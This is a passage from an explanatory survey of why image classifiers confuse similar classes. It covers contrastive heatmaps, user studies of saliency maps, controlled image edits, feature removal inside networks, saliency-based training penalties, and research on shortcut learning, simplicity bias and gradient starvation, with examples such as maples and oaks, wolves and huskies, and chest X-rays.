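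Some methods go further and give credit to individual detectors. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), methods that pass credit backwards layer by layer already calculate a value for every unit, but researchers have usually ignored these values. A researcher could use them to measure how much a red detector contributed to each of two class scores. This is useful only if the detector responds to red and little else.

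### What people learn from heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict what a network will do. They showed 64 people with technical backgrounds 14 pictures, half of cats and half of horses, and asked whether a VGG-16 would report the animal in each one. Participants also saw 12 similar pictures with the network's answers, six right and six wrong. Half the participants saw heatmaps for these examples, but not for the picture they were judging.

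Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups scored lower than the 71% they would have got by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 pictures. However, the participants didn't know the proportions.

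Participants' predictions were least accurate when the network made a mistake. Across all participants, 79.4% of predictions were right when the network correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it detected an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one. People mostly expected the network to be right. The study wasn't designed to compare these cases, and it didn't show heatmaps for two competing classes.

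The participants also named the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features named were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs, fur or the animal's outline. The share was 54.6% among the others, who more often mentioned colour, background or picture quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a general property such as colour or contrast can affect the network's answer without belonging to any particular pixels, so a heatmap may draw attention away from it. They didn't alter the colours in the pictures, so it is unknown whether participants who saw heatmaps mentioned colour less often because they had been misled or because they had learned something true about this network.

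## Experiments that alter the image or the training

Confusion matrices and heatmaps can suggest that a network mistakes maples for oaks because of their leaf colour. If so, the network's answer should change when the leaves are a different colour. To test this, researchers have to change the colour, or retrain the network to rely on it less, and count the mistakes again.

### What an edit has to control for

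In the earlier example with four image regions, erasing the fur would lower both scores by 1.6 and leave dog ahead, while erasing the face would put cat ahead, 2.2 to 1.8. Both edits lower the dog score a lot, but only the second corrects the mistake. A test of a confusion therefore has to measure the difference between the two scores.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured only how far the predicted class's score falls when a visual cue is removed, so fur would count as evidence for dog. Their precautions are still useful for studying confusions. They compared each photograph with a matched copy that lacked only the cue, and discarded pairs in which the edit failed, changed much else in the scene or left obvious traces.

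Even a clean edit can make a picture unusual, and that alone may change the network's answer. A control edit changes the picture about as much but leaves the suspected feature in place. For the maples, this could mean recolouring the sky or turning red leaves yellow. Removing the same cue in two ways also helps, because each has different side effects. Burgert and colleagues had a second edit for each cue, such as shuffling the colour channels instead of converting to greyscale.

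Software can search for a small change that flips the network's answer, but the change it finds may have little to do with the feature being studied. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with two edited portraits. In one, the software changed the mouth into a smile, while in the other it left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque. The search can also produce a barely visible pattern resembling random noise, which can flip the answer without altering anything a person would call a feature.

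### Ten recoloured trees

Fröhlich and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of confusion between two specific classes. They noticed that the maples in CIFAR-100 often have red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks are mostly green. They recoloured five pictures of each tree by hand and ran them through their trained ResNet-50 again.

| Pictures | First answer | New leaf colour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
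| 3 autumn maples | Maple | Green | Two became oak, one became willow |
| 1 green maple | Oak | Autumn | Became maple |
| 1 green maple | Maple | Autumn | Stayed maple, with its probability up from 14.62% to 15.67% |
| 2 oaks | Oak | Autumn | Became maple |
| 3 oaks | Oak | Autumn | Stayed oak, but maple became more probable |

For all ten pictures, the network's output shifted in the direction that the colour explanation predicts, and for six the predicted class changed. But there were no control edits, and nine of the ten results also fit the explanation that any edit makes the network less confident in its original classification. When that confidence falls, the network tends to switch to its second-ranked class, which for these trees is often the other species. The exception is the green maple that the network already classified correctly, because its new colour raised the network's confidence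 by about one percentage point.

Ten pictures are also too few to estimate what share of the maple–oak errors are due to colour. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest collecting pictures of both trees in every season, but did not retrain the network on such a set.

If colour is the cause, the network relies on leaf colour because it distinguishes most maples from most oaks in the training pictures, and it fails on the exceptions. The confusion then doesn't come from a feature the two classes share. Relying on colour could also explain why the network mistook maples for oaks more often than the reverse, provided that the dataset contains more green maples than red oaks.

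### Removing a feature inside the network

Editing the pixels usually changes several features at once. Researchers can instead remove one feature from the activations and let the rest of the network recalculate the scores. To find features that match a recognisable property, many use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

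In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on a CLIP transformer. In a photograph of a blue jay, the most active feature on the wing also responded to blue feathers in other pictures. Reducing this distinguishing feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This is a single illustrated example, however, and it would have been more convincing if they had compared it with reducing an equally active but unrelated feature.

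Such clear results may be uncommon. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of eight features in an aircraft classifier, with random features as controls. The researchers suppressed each feature in the 50 images that activated it most, first at its strongest location and then everywhere. Suppressing one feature had a larger effect than suppressing the others, but no predicted class changed. A network can spread the evidence for a class over many features, so a test that counts only changed predictions will miss small effects.

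Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measured the score difference itself. They broke down the activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 into ten recurring patterns per class, which they call concepts. For beagles and English foxhounds, two breeds that the network often confused, they calculated how much each beagle concept contributed to

M = S(beagle) − S(foxhound)

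They then removed concepts and recalculated M. If **a** is the list of activations and **w** is a concept's direction, scaled to length one, removing the concept gives

**a**′ = **a** − (**a**·**w**)**w**

Across 202 pairs of classes, removing a pair's two highest-ranked concepts changed M more in the predicted direction than removing two random concepts. This result is partly arithmetic, because only the last layer separates these activations from the scores, so removing a concept with a large calculated share of M should change M. The test confirms that the ranking describes the network's final step, but it doesn't show that a concept corresponds to what a person sees in the example pictures.

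The comparison between breeds is more informative. Several important beagle concepts also raised the foxhound score, so their effects partly cancelled. More of the same concepts favoured beagle over the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confused with beagles less often. This pattern is expected if shared features leave the network with little to tell a confused pair apart. However, removing the top two concepts for beagle and foxhound also changed how strongly the network favoured dogs over everything else, so even this targeted change affected shared evidence. Visser and colleagues also didn't count how many beagles the network misclassified before and after the removal.

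*FaCT* (2025) breaks down a confusion between basketball and volleyball in a similar way. Concepts for the ball, jerseys, a man in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to both classes' scores. An earlier method, which looked for concepts in each class separately, found a floor concept for both sports but could not show that it was the same one. The contributions in *FaCT* suggest which parts of the image to edit. Blurring the ball, for instance, should lower both scores by similar amounts.

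Where researchers remove a feature also matters. Wang and Lu copied activations from the picture without the cue into the original picture, but only at the cue's location, and repeated this at each layer. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect this undid:

W = [S(original) − S(after copying)] / [S(original) − S(without cue)]

W was high in the early layers. In the middle layers, information about the cue spread to other locations, although replacing the activations at the cue's own location still undid much of the effect. In deeper layers, W fell and stayed low. Suppressing a late activation at the cat's ear may therefore have no effect even if the ear caused the mistake, because information about the ear has already spread to other locations.

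### Training a network to separate its heatmaps

If overlapping evidence causes confusion, training a network to rely on different evidence for each class should reduce that confusion. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a loss term that penalized overlap between the saliency maps of the true class and its closest rival, both at the last convolutional layer and at an earlier one. Another penalty kept the earlier layer's map on the object. For the maps, they mostly used their own variant of Grad-CAM, which averages only the positive gradients.

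Their headline gains in accuracy are 3.33 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 4.8 on 200 species of birds and 0.92 on ImageNet. However, the 4.8-point gain is for a ResNet-101 trained with the new method over an ordinary ResNet-50, and the 0.92-point gain applies when the network classifies ten crops of each picture and combines the answers. The table compares networks with the same architecture, tested in the same way.

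| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | With heatmap penalties | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 72.78% | 76.11% | 3.33 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 81.7% | 86.2% | 4.5 |
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, one crop | 69.51% | 69.90% | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, ten crops | 72.12% | 73.04% | 0.92 |

Wang and colleagues also added the penalties one after another to the ResNet-50 trained on birds. Separating the maps at the earlier layer raised accuracy by 3.45 points. Keeping those maps on the object added 0.62 points, and separating the maps at the last layer added 0.43. They never tried the last layer's penalty alone, and whichever penalty is added first may produce most of the gain, so these results don't show that the last layer matters least.

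The type of heatmap mattered too. With ordinary Grad-CAM in place of their own variant, the gain on CIFAR-100 was only 1.24 points.

It is unclear whether separation caused these gains. Any extra penalty can keep a network from memorising its training pictures, and a penalty at an earlier layer also gives that layer a more direct training signal. To test this, the researchers could have separated the true class's map from that of a randomly chosen class. If that helped just as much, the gains would not depend on separating the classes that the network confuses.

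A network can also reduce the overlap without learning better features. As shown earlier, changing a feature's weight by the same amount for every class changes the overlap but not the probabilities. Wang and colleagues did find that the probabilities of the true class and its closest rival were further apart after training, but they didn't report whether particular confusions, such as between two species of gull, became rarer.

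### Teaching AlexNet the groups

Alsallakh and colleagues changed the training by attaching extra classifiers to AlexNet's convolutional layers, because they had found that its early layers could already separate broad groups of classes. The classifier on the first layer sorted pictures into three broad groups, and those on later layers used more and narrower groups. Each added its error to the training signal. After training, the researchers removed the extra classifiers, leaving the network the same size as before.

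On ImageNet, the share of images whose top answer was wrong fell from 42.6% to 34.33%, and the share whose correct class was not among the top five answers fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the information about groups.

Their own remarks suggest two other causes. They note that the extra errors update the early layers directly, which helps because the training signal often weakens on its way back through a deep network. They also note that a network trained for several goals is less likely to memorise its training pictures. Neither benefit requires the groups to be meaningful. A suitable control would use random groups of the same sizes, like those Malashin and colleagues later used.

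The improvement was also so large that most of it must have involved finer distinctions than the broadest one, between natural objects and artefacts. In the networks that Alsallakh and colleagues examined, less than 2% of errors confused a natural object with an artefact. If the same was true of AlexNet, preventing all such errors would have lowered its error rate by less than 1 percentage point, but the rate fell by 8.3 points.

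In later work by Malashin and colleagues, a ResNet-50 learned the broad groups early in training from class labels alone, which makes explicit groups look less necessary. That doesn't show whether group labels would have helped it further.

### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Wang and colleagues assumed that improving a network's heatmaps would improve its answers. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with a similar assumption but found evidence against it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures in which a misleading feature correlated with the correct label, then tested it on pictures with the correlation reversed. Each training picture came with a mask marking the region that should matter.

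They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

- **Masked:** The network trains only on pictures whose pixels outside the region are shuffled.
- **ActDiff:** A penalty makes the activations for the full picture similar to those for the shuffled version.
- **Adversarial:** A second network tries to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the classifier learns to prevent this.
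- **GradMask:** A penalty reduces the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the region.
- **Right for the Right Reasons:** A similar penalty applies to the gradient of the summed log probabilities.

In the first, artificial task, the network had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. During training, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer. With ordinary training, the network learned the position of the box and got the test pictures wrong. All five alternatives to ordinary training reduced its dependence on the box, and networks with better heatmaps generally did better on the test.

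The other two tasks used chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training pictures of sick patients came from just one of the two hospital collections used. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test pictures reversed both patterns.

The table gives the AUC and map overlap for each task. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Map overlap is the area shared by the mask and the brightest pixels of a gradient heatmap, divided by the total area the two cover together. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

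| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: map overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff gave the best predictions, although its heatmaps matched the mask slightly less well than those from ordinary training. GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its predictions were no better than chance. On the heart task, the masked images gave the highest average AUC without improving the heatmaps. The AUC differences on the heart task are small compared with the variation between runs, so the pneumonia results are stronger evidence.

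When the training images contained no misleading pattern, better heatmaps again improved classification only slightly. On the heart task, GradMask raised heatmap overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 and AUC from 0.93 to 0.94.

The study is limited by its small, two-class medical datasets and extreme reversals between training and test, and Viviano and colleagues caution against ruling out a relationship in other settings. For the heart task, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, so a good score meant little more than that the heatmap avoided those edges. The experiments also concern misleading features in general, not the confusion of similar classes.

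A better-looking heatmap need not mean a better network. One reason is that the misleading feature may lie inside the marked region. Differences in contrast between two hospitals' X-ray machines, for example, would affect the lungs as well as the shoulders. Viviano and colleagues also point out that a filter learned from patterns inside the region can respond to similar patterns outside it.

Another reason is that a network can keep a gradient penalty low while still using the feature. Suppose a marker in the corner adds 5 points to a score as soon as it is faintly visible, and nothing more as it gets clearer. When the marker is clear, a small change to it doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap is dark there. Removing the marker would still lower the score by 5 points.

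One of the pneumonia results fits this explanation. Viviano and colleagues also made heatmaps by blanking out parts of each picture and recording how the output changed. These heatmaps matched the mask no better after GradMask than after ordinary training, with an overlap of 0.08 for both. Only the maps based on gradients improved, and GradMask trains the network to change its gradients.

Wang and Lu found that traces of a cue spread inside the network, so a heatmap drawn from the last layer could be bright on the object even when some of the evidence came from the background.

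### A procedure for one confused pair

Together, these experiments suggest how to investigate a single confusion. Maple and oak serve as the example.

1. **Count the confusions.** Use pictures that the network did not train on, and keep the two directions separate. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) describes a simple way to choose a pair, which is to rank all pairs of classes by their number of errors and start at the top. Set aside some pictures for the last step, and check the rest for wrong labels.

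2. **Draw contrastive heatmaps.** For maples that the network calls oak, map the exact difference between the oak and maple scores. Do the same for maples that it classifies correctly. A region that favours oak only in the misclassified pictures is a good place to look for the cause.

3. **State a hypothesis about the feature.** "The network looks at the leaves" is too vague, because the leaves have a colour, a texture and a shape. "Green leaves raise the oak score relative to the maple score" predicts the result of a particular edit. It also predicts the reverse, that autumn leaves should make an oak look more like a maple.

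4. **Edit the feature and make a control edit.** Give each green maple autumn leaves in one copy and a different shade of green in another. If D is the oak score minus the maple score, the effect of autumn colour is D(autumn copy) − D(control copy). Record both scores as well. If an edit lowers them equally, the feature is shared. Check too whether the errors have simply moved to a third class, as when one of the recoloured maples became a willow.

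5. **Repeat the test on new pictures.** Use the pictures set aside at the start, and count the errors as well as measuring D. Suppose that the network calls 30 of 100 maples "oak" in the control copies and 22 in the autumn copies. If 10 maples are misread only in the control copy and 2 only in the autumn copy, those 12 pictures carry all the information about the difference. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

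*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that automates much of this cycle. The agent proposes a feature that a network may rely on, edits or generates pictures to test for it, and reaches a conclusion. A language model then describes new pictures of the same kind of object with and without the feature, and an image generator produces them. If the network's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the agent revises its conclusion. In one case, the agent first concluded that a network responded to teddy bears in educational settings, but the new pictures showed that the network gave its highest scores to bears that a child was playing with.

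Li and colleagues checked the agent against known answers by building 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds fully only to birds on a beach. The agent's conclusions became more accurate with repeated retesting. It examines one score at a time, so researchers studying maples and oaks would have to give it the difference between the two scores instead. Generated pictures may also have quirks of their own, which is a reason to include real photographs in the final test.

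Fröhlich and colleagues tested leaf colour only in a fully trained network. Running the same autumn and control pictures through versions of the network saved during training would show when leaf colour begins to affect the choice between maple and oak, and whether its influence later fades.

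## When a superficial feature is a shortcut

If a network recognises maples by their red and yellow leaves, leaf colour seems to be a shortcut, because it helps the network separate two classes, at least in pictures like those it trained on. The term doesn't seem to fit when a half-trained network confuses cats with dogs because it has picked up fur and eyes but little else, since those features don't help it tell the two apart.

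### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Its simplest example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify them by position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the arrangement changed.

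They compare several rules that a network might use for this task:

- **White pixels:** Answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too.
- **Memorised pictures:** This works on the training pictures but not on new ones.
- **Position, or the number of white pixels:** Both work on new pictures of the same kind, since the moons are also smaller than the stars. They fail when position or size varies.
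- **Shape:** This works in all these conditions, and it is the rule people usually have in mind.

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so results on it can't distinguish between the last three rules. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what people want the network to do and the conditions in which they will use it.

### Three kinds of superficial feature

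A superficial feature can be shared by both classes, linked to one class by accident of the data, or simple but informative. Many papers call accidental features "spurious" and those that stay reliable "core".

| Kind of feature | Example | Ordinary test pictures | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Fur, for cat against dog | Doesn't separate the pair | Doesn't separate the pair |
| Accidental | Snow, for wolf against husky | Separates most pictures | Misleads |
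| Informative | Stripes, for zebra against horse | Separates most pictures | Still helps in most cases |

Fröhlich and colleagues trained a transformer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and found that it confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats, but neither with Persian cats. "Tabby" is a fur pattern rather than a breed, and many of the Egyptian cats have it, while the Persian cats don't. This shared feature separates both classes from Persian cats but not from each other.

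Two eyes above a nose are a feature cats and dogs share, while muzzle length is informative because it helps tell them apart. Neither feature results from how people collected the pictures, so a network that relies on muzzle length isn't taking a shortcut, even though the muzzle is only a small part of the animal.

Red leaves are real evidence about what kind of tree is pictured, but the CIFAR-100 pictures exaggerate the colour difference between trees because of the seasons in which they were taken. A rule based on colour would work on the usual test pictures but fail on pictures taken in summer, when the leaves are green.

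In the best-known example of an accidental feature, from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and it then called a husky a wolf when there was snow in the picture. They chose the pictures to produce a bad classifier, to test whether explanations would help people notice the fault. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn such a rule, but not how often this happens by chance. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives a similar example, in which models mistake a cow on sand for a camel because camels usually appear in deserts.

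Fröhlich's network mistook some flatfish for men, but this is poor evidence that it learned a shortcut. Anglers appear in the flatfish pictures by accident, and if the network had learned to treat them as a sign of flatfish, it should sometimes call a man a flatfish, which it doesn't. It seems to treat a person as evidence for "man", which is reasonable. The anglers also cause errors on ordinary test pictures, where a shortcut would normally help. The confusion does reveal a problem with the dataset, because the pictures show both a person and a fish but the label names only one. The network could still have learned a narrower rule, such as one based on a person holding something up.

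### Does early confusion reveal a shortcut?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Partway through training, networks often confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs.
2. They do so because they rely on superficial features that both classes have.
3. Relying on superficial features is shortcut learning.

Training records support the premise that classifiers confuse similar classes early on, except at the very start, when errors fall on a few hub classes. Shared features are a plausible but incomplete explanation for this confusion. They cancel out when the classifier compares two classes, so the error must also involve distinguishing features that are weak, unreliable or missing.

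The argument fails at its third premise. A shortcut has to work on ordinary test pictures, and a feature that both classes share doesn't separate them there. Fur isn't a shortcut for telling animals from trucks either, because it is good evidence that something is an animal.

The two situations look different in a confusion matrix. Suppose a test set has 100 wolves, 95 of them in snow, and 100 huskies, 5 of them in snow.

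| Rule | Errors on these 200 pictures | Errors if half of each class is in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a dog-like animal, then guesses | About 100 | About 100 |
| Answers "wolf" if there is snow | 10 | 100 |

A network that has learned only the features the classes share often confuses them, while one that has learned a shortcut rarely does until conditions change and the shortcut stops working. Frequent confusion on ordinary pictures may therefore mean only that the network hasn't yet learned to tell the classes apart, and a sudden drop in confusion could mean that it has just learned a shortcut.

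### When confusion is evidence of a shortcut

The snow rule's ten errors are the five wolves without snow and the five huskies with it. This pattern is much more informative than the number of errors. If a network mislabels green maples as oaks and red oaks as maples, but gets most other maples and oaks right, it probably relies on colour.

An overall error rate can hide such a pattern. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men were the rarest group, at only 0.85% of the training pictures. The network classified 94.6% of test pictures correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. If blond men are as rare in the test set, they account for less than a tenth of all errors, so a two-class confusion matrix would barely show the problem.

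The pattern may appear early in training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a network's early output separates examples that have an accidental feature from those that don't. If this holds for trees, a copy of the network saved early in training should already score autumn maples differently from green ones.

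Even then, the exceptions might be hard for another reason; perhaps the green maples are also smaller or blurred. Researchers could test this by changing the leaf colour and counting the errors again, or by using pictures in which colour isn't linked to the type of tree. If a confusion fades with more training on the same pictures, the network probably just hadn't finished learning. If it persists only for the exceptions, a shortcut is more likely. But the network may also memorise the exceptions in its training set, so researchers need to count errors on new ones.

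### Simple features can displace better ones

A network may keep using a feature it learned early. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this with images that had a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection in the top half and a CIFAR-10 vehicle in the bottom half. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could use either half to get the right answer.

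Four convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy on images that showed a digit in one half and a car or truck in the other. The researchers then paired the halves at random. Accuracy fell to chance when the digit no longer matched the label, but when the vehicle no longer matched, even the distribution of the scores stayed almost the same. Yet a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so the difference between cars and trucks was learnable. The four networks would never confuse the two classes on ordinary test images, where both halves match the label, although they made no use of the vehicles.

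A network's tendency to find simple rules is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A network trained on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones used only the simple feature, even though each feature alone could predict the class perfectly.

In another artificial dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. Small networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and got about 95% of test examples right. With that feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. So even on ordinary test data, a shortcut can cause errors that the network could have avoided by learning a better rule. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling swans from bears by colour, which fails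 for polar bears.

This limits the argument against treating confusion between classes as a sign of a shortcut. A classifier that uses a shortcut normally does better than guessing, but it may keep making a small number of errors on ordinary pictures. Those errors would again be on the exceptions to the shortcut.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the joined-picture test with ten classes. When the digits and photographs no longer matched, the network's answers followed the digit about 99% of the time. Researchers use these artificial datasets because their features are easy to define. There is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. But a digit pasted above a truck is a cleaner and more reliable cue than almost anything in a real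 photograph.

### How one feature starves another

The training rule for the final layer helps explain why a network can stop learning too soon. Each correction is proportional to 1 − P(true class), so an image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has little effect on any weight.

Suppose the training pictures of wolves and huskies have the same proportions of snow as before. At first, the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every picture produces a correction of 0.5 times the activation. Once the network has learned that snow means wolf with 95% probability, a typical picture produces a correction of only 0.05 times the activation. The few exceptions produce 0.95, which brings the average to about 0.1. The network then learns about ears and muzzles roughly a fifth as fast as at first. If every wolf picture had snow and no husky picture did, the correction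 could keep shrinking towards zero.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and used it to explain why frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a formal definition. If s₁ is the strength of one feature in the training data and z₂* is the trained network's response to another, the first starves the second when

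dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one feature makes the network respond less to another when the first is the stronger of the two and they overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof of this result assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

The result shows that, with cross-entropy, learning a strong feature can leave a weak one permanently underused. In the theory of linear networks with squared error, by contrast, the network learns a strong mode sooner, but this doesn't interfere with learning a weak one if the initial weights line up with the modes.

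Pezeshki and colleagues then tried to prevent starvation with a method they call spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores instead of large weights. This keeps the network from becoming too confident about easy pictures, so those pictures keep producing corrections.

One experiment used coloured digits, and the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, depending on the set, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels were also wrong, so no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy.

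| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour, but it was less confident about colour, so the shape could outweigh it when both were present. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the misleading colour, both coloured-digit networks were right 9.4% of the time. Starvation isn't the whole explanation for the ordinary network's failure, because colour was also the more reliable feature in the training pictures. The researchers had to use the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, which they wouldn't normally be able to do.

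On the celebrity photographs, a variant of the method raised accuracy on the rarest group from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. One would expect this trade-off if the shortcut had been helping on ordinary pictures.

They also trained a convolutional network on only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 95.3% with spectral decoupling. If starvation were a major cause of the remaining cat–dog errors, reducing it should have helped more. This result fits the view that these errors mostly don't come from shortcuts. The evidence is indirect, though, because spectral decoupling may not have brought out the features that matter.

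### Which accidental features become shortcuts

Murali, Yu and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* (2023) that an accidental feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They measure difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer, they classify a picture by comparing its activations with those of the most similar training pictures. The prediction depth is the first layer after which the predicted class no longer changes, so easy pictures have a low depth.

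They also stacked pictures in pairs, with the accidental feature on top and the core feature below. In the training set, each half predicted the label perfectly. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top half to test whether the network could classify the images from the core feature alone. The table gives the average prediction depth of each source in brackets.

| Accidental feature (top) | Core feature (bottom) | Accuracy, both halves | Accuracy, top blanked |
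|---|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Clothes (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothes (3.9) | 100.0% | 50.8% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 100.0% | 50.5% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 100.0% | 68.8% |

The network ignored the accidental feature when it was harder and usually depended on it when it was easier, though results in the easier case varied a great deal between runs. All six networks did almost equally well on ordinary test pictures, so their accuracy didn't show which ones depended on the accidental feature.

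The claim is partly a matter of definition, because Murali and colleagues define a potential shortcut as an accidental feature that is easier to predict than the label. The experiment gives the definition some support, but it only compares features that are clearly easier or harder. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that linear classifiers can rely on an accidental feature even when the core feature is easy to learn.

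Prediction depth can also reveal a possible shortcut early in training. Murali and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube often visible in the X-ray. After the first epoch, many X-rays already had a very low prediction depth, and their number stayed nearly constant for the rest of training. This is suspicious because the diagnosis is difficult even for radiologists. Heatmaps from the early layers highlighted drains and irrelevant objects. The trained network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without (0.5 is chance).

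In all their experiments, the warning appeared within two epochs, while the accuracy curves looked normal. But a low prediction depth shows only that a picture is easy for the network to classify. Red strawberries and striped zebras might be easy for good reasons. The method works when someone has an independent idea of how hard the task should be. Heatmaps, despite their limits, can then suggest where to look. For cats and dogs, researchers would have to measure the depth at which the network separates the two classes from each other, because early layers may legitimately separate animals from vehicles.

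### Shortcuts in the frequencies of a picture

Some shortcuts have no obvious location, because a network can rely on a small set of the frequencies that make up a picture. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for such sets in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023). For each class, they removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, removed the rest from every test picture, and ran the network again.

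If the network still recognises the class, the remaining frequencies are enough for it to do so. If it also gives that label to pictures of other things, those frequencies may be a shortcut. The table shows some of the results. For the last row, the researchers trained the network on pictures repainted in other styles, which is supposed to encourage it to use shape.

| Network and class | Own pictures recognised, filtered | Other pictures given this label, filtered | Other pictures given this label, unfiltered |
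|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, container ship | 54% | 18.9% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16, container ship | 70% | 42.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, Siamese cat | 80% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18 trained on repainted pictures, Siamese cat | 98% | 54.7% | 1.1% |

The network in the last row mistook more than half of the filtered pictures of other classes for Siamese cats, but it rarely made this mistake with ordinary pictures, so the usual confusion matrix would again not have shown the problem. Training meant to discourage reliance on texture had produced a different shortcut, which Wang and colleagues describe as based on shape.

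The filtered pictures look very unusual, so some of the errors may reflect a default prediction for any badly degraded picture. Keeping a random 5% of frequencies would be a useful control.

Wang and colleagues also found that a network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.8% confidence. Stripes are useful for recognising zebras, but a network that relies on them alone will mislabel a zebra-patterned shirt. Their other evidence about zebras is weaker. They count it as a failure that networks trained on zebras seldom label pictures of horses "zebra", but that label would be wrong.

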